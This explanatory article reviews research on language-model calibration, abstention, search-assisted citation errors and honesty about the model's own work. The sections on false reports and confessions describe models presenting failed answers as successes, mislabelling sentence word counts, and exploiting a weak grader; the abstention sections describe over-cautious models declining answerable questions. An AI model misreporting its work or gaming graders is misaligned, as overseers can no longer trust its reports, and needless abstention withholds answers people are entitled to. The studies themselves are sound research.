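A model can become miscalibrated without changing if people start asking it different questions. Suppose it states 90% confidence in every answer about a person. In the test set, five sixths of these questions are about well-known people, and it gets 98% of them right. The rest are about obscure people, and it gets 50% of them right. Overall it is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if a genealogist asks only about obscure people, half of the answers will be false, even though the model still states 90% confidence in each.

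After RLCR training, Wang and colleagues' model was 39.1% less accurate on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of math problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Trained calibration partly carries over to more distant subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training on mathematics problems that also improved calibration on graduate-level science questions and trivia. It treats SimpleQA as a more extreme change of subject and concludes that calibration on new material remains difficult.

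*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a correction to models' confidence scores that was fitted on one set of questions and applied to another. On average, the correction lowered the ECE by 13.88 points but raised the ranking score by only 0.24. Overall confidence was better calibrated, but the scores were hardly better at singling out wrong answers. The correction worked less well when either set was PopQA, which includes many questions about rarely mentioned people and things, where a warning would be most useful.

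A threshold chosen on one subject can also make a model too cautious on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes thresholds set to keep errors below a chosen limit. A threshold from one set of general-knowledge questions let through no answers on another. When the researchers took a threshold from one multiple-choice exam and used it on a second, a Llama model answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when they set the threshold on the second exam. Models from two other families answered none with the borrowed threshold.

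The evidence on trained abstention conflicts. *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and to state what information is missing. In its developers' own tests, the model also did this on subjects outside its training data, and its accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. But on *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents with each question, the same model scored 44.9%, below the 49.1% of the model it was made from. Its training had not included retrieved documents, which made the test demanding.

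*DeclineCraft* also covers a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain whenever the supplied documents don't contain the answer. After training, the model correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, so about 170 correct answers were lost. Part of this loss occurred because the benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, while the model was trained to abstain when the answer isn't in the documents.

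The ability to recognize unanswerable questions may transfer better to new datasets in larger models. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports on probes, small trained additions to an otherwise unchanged model, that learn to mark questions as unanswerable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on one dataset caught only 8% of the unanswerable questions in another. A probe trained on a third dataset wrongly marked 70% to 91% of the answerable questions in other datasets as unanswerable. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the first probe caught 85% of the unanswerable questions. Even then, one transferred probe did slightly worse than giving the untrained model "cannot answer" as an option.

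These are all small models, and commercial developers can train on far more varied questions, which should leave fewer subjects unfamiliar. The results are still a reason to test a model's confidence and abstention separately on each subject where people will rely on it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) similarly notes, in summarising earlier work, that abstention taught by example carries over poorly to new domains.

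### Search, citations and checking

A model can avoid many uncertain answers by using tools instead of relying on memory. It can search the web for an obscure date, use a calculator for multiplication, and run a program to see whether it works. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. That is close to the highest possible score, since an estimated 3% of the benchmark's questions contain errors.

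Search is less effective for long answers, so Fan and colleagues built HalluHard. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, a judge takes a sample of claims and checks whether each cited source exists and is correctly described, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

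On the research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's errors over whether a source exists from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims. Errors over whether the source supports the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. That is a larger fall in percentage points, but it leaves unsupported claims four times as common as bad references. An invented source also can't support anything, so many claims failed both checks. Subtracting the reference errors from the overall hallucination rate shows how many claims had a real source that didn't support them:

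| Research questions | All hallucinated claims | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source that doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search halved these errors for Claude but barely changed them for GPT-5.2-thinking, whose improvement came almost entirely from better references. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which tended to cite encyclopaedic pages. A real link to a paper the model hasn't read is arguably more misleading than an invented link, because a reader who clicks on it will find that the paper exists.

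Averaged over all four fields, the hallucination rate with search was 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited page doesn't contain it, even if the claim is true. Search didn't lower the rate in every field. Claude's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0% of responses, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6% of claims, though both rises are small enough to be chance.

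A confidence threshold is hard to apply to a long answer, such as the biography of 20 claims. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions. In that test, models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. The researchers think this is because obscure works leave some trace in the training data, which makes models more likely to guess. Some mistakes also persist within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

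Fan and colleagues tested models from 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced. Somewhat newer models show little improvement in tests on other tasks. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models made up between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they mentioned, and the best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024. On the hardest part of *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, and the older o3 15.5%. That part consists of tasks that many models had failed, so these rates overstate how often the models err in general.

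Lookup tools fix some of these errors more easily than others. A program can check a package name against a public registry, or a reference against a library catalogue, before the user sees it. That would remove most invented references, which are still common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder because it requires reading the source. A second model can do this, as the HalluHard judge does, but it will sometimes be wrong. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading of sources to reduce unsupported claims. They consider obscure facts the harder problem because new ones keep appearing.

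Search also depends on what people have written. It can't find a birthday that nobody published, and it may return pages that repeat a misconception. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. The model then has to judge which page to trust, and its confidence in that judgement can be wrong for the same reasons.

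### False reports about its own work

When a model describes what it did while working on an answer, such as "I ran the tests and they passed", the user can't check the claim against web pages. The user needs either a log of the model's actions or an honest report from the model.

A model that repeats its grader's mistake about knuckle cracking is honest but wrong, and more training with the same grader won't correct it. A model can also be dishonest about its work, by presenting a solution as a success when it has signs that the solution failed. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, Hu and colleagues recorded wrong answers from models that got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

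Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how often models admit that an attempt has failed. In their main task, a model must combine four numbers to reach a target, and a program checks the result. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its failures. They then trained it with a reward for right answers only and repeated this second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

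The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%. In the other failures, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of all failures. Among 19 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, they made up 2% to 59%.

The reward did not consistently discourage admissions. On average, the 20 models admitted 63% of their failures, compared with 68% before reinforcement learning, and half admitted more than before. The reward did not depend on whether a model admitted its failures, so small accidents of training determined how common admissions became. Changing only how the computer split up the same calculations, which affects rounding, made the admission rate vary from 19% to 85%.

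The same thing happened when Feng and colleagues trained models to write a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", with no rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to include the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Honest reporting is therefore at risk whenever the objective doesn't specify it, even if nothing rewards lying.

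A penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed attempts in the correct format, made the results more consistent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%. For the smaller model, the penalty halved the variation in admission rates but lowered accuracy somewhat. Some other model families didn't show such wide variation. The experiments used small models and artificial puzzles, and they don't show whether a model that stayed silent had detected its mistake.

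### Training a model to confess

Developers can also reward a model directly for admitting faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a confession, a report that lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did each of those things, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

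In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, a rate of 4.4% would mean it hid or missed 22% of its violations.

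OpenAI also tested training with a weak model as the grader. The model learned to exploit this grader in its main answers, which scored higher with the weak grader but became less accurate, as judged by a stronger one. Its confessions had an equally weak grader but became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than an invented one that convinces a grader. That is encouraging, but an invented account may be easy to produce on tasks where the grader has no evidence to check it against.

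The method exposes bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it, and OpenAI describes the trial as a small-scale proof of concept. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with programming tasks, rewarding admissions increased them as long as the model still made some, but couldn't bring them back once they had disappeared from its answers.

Confessions also do little to expose sincere falsehoods. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Someone who relies on confessions to find errors will therefore still miss false answers that the model doesn't detect as false.
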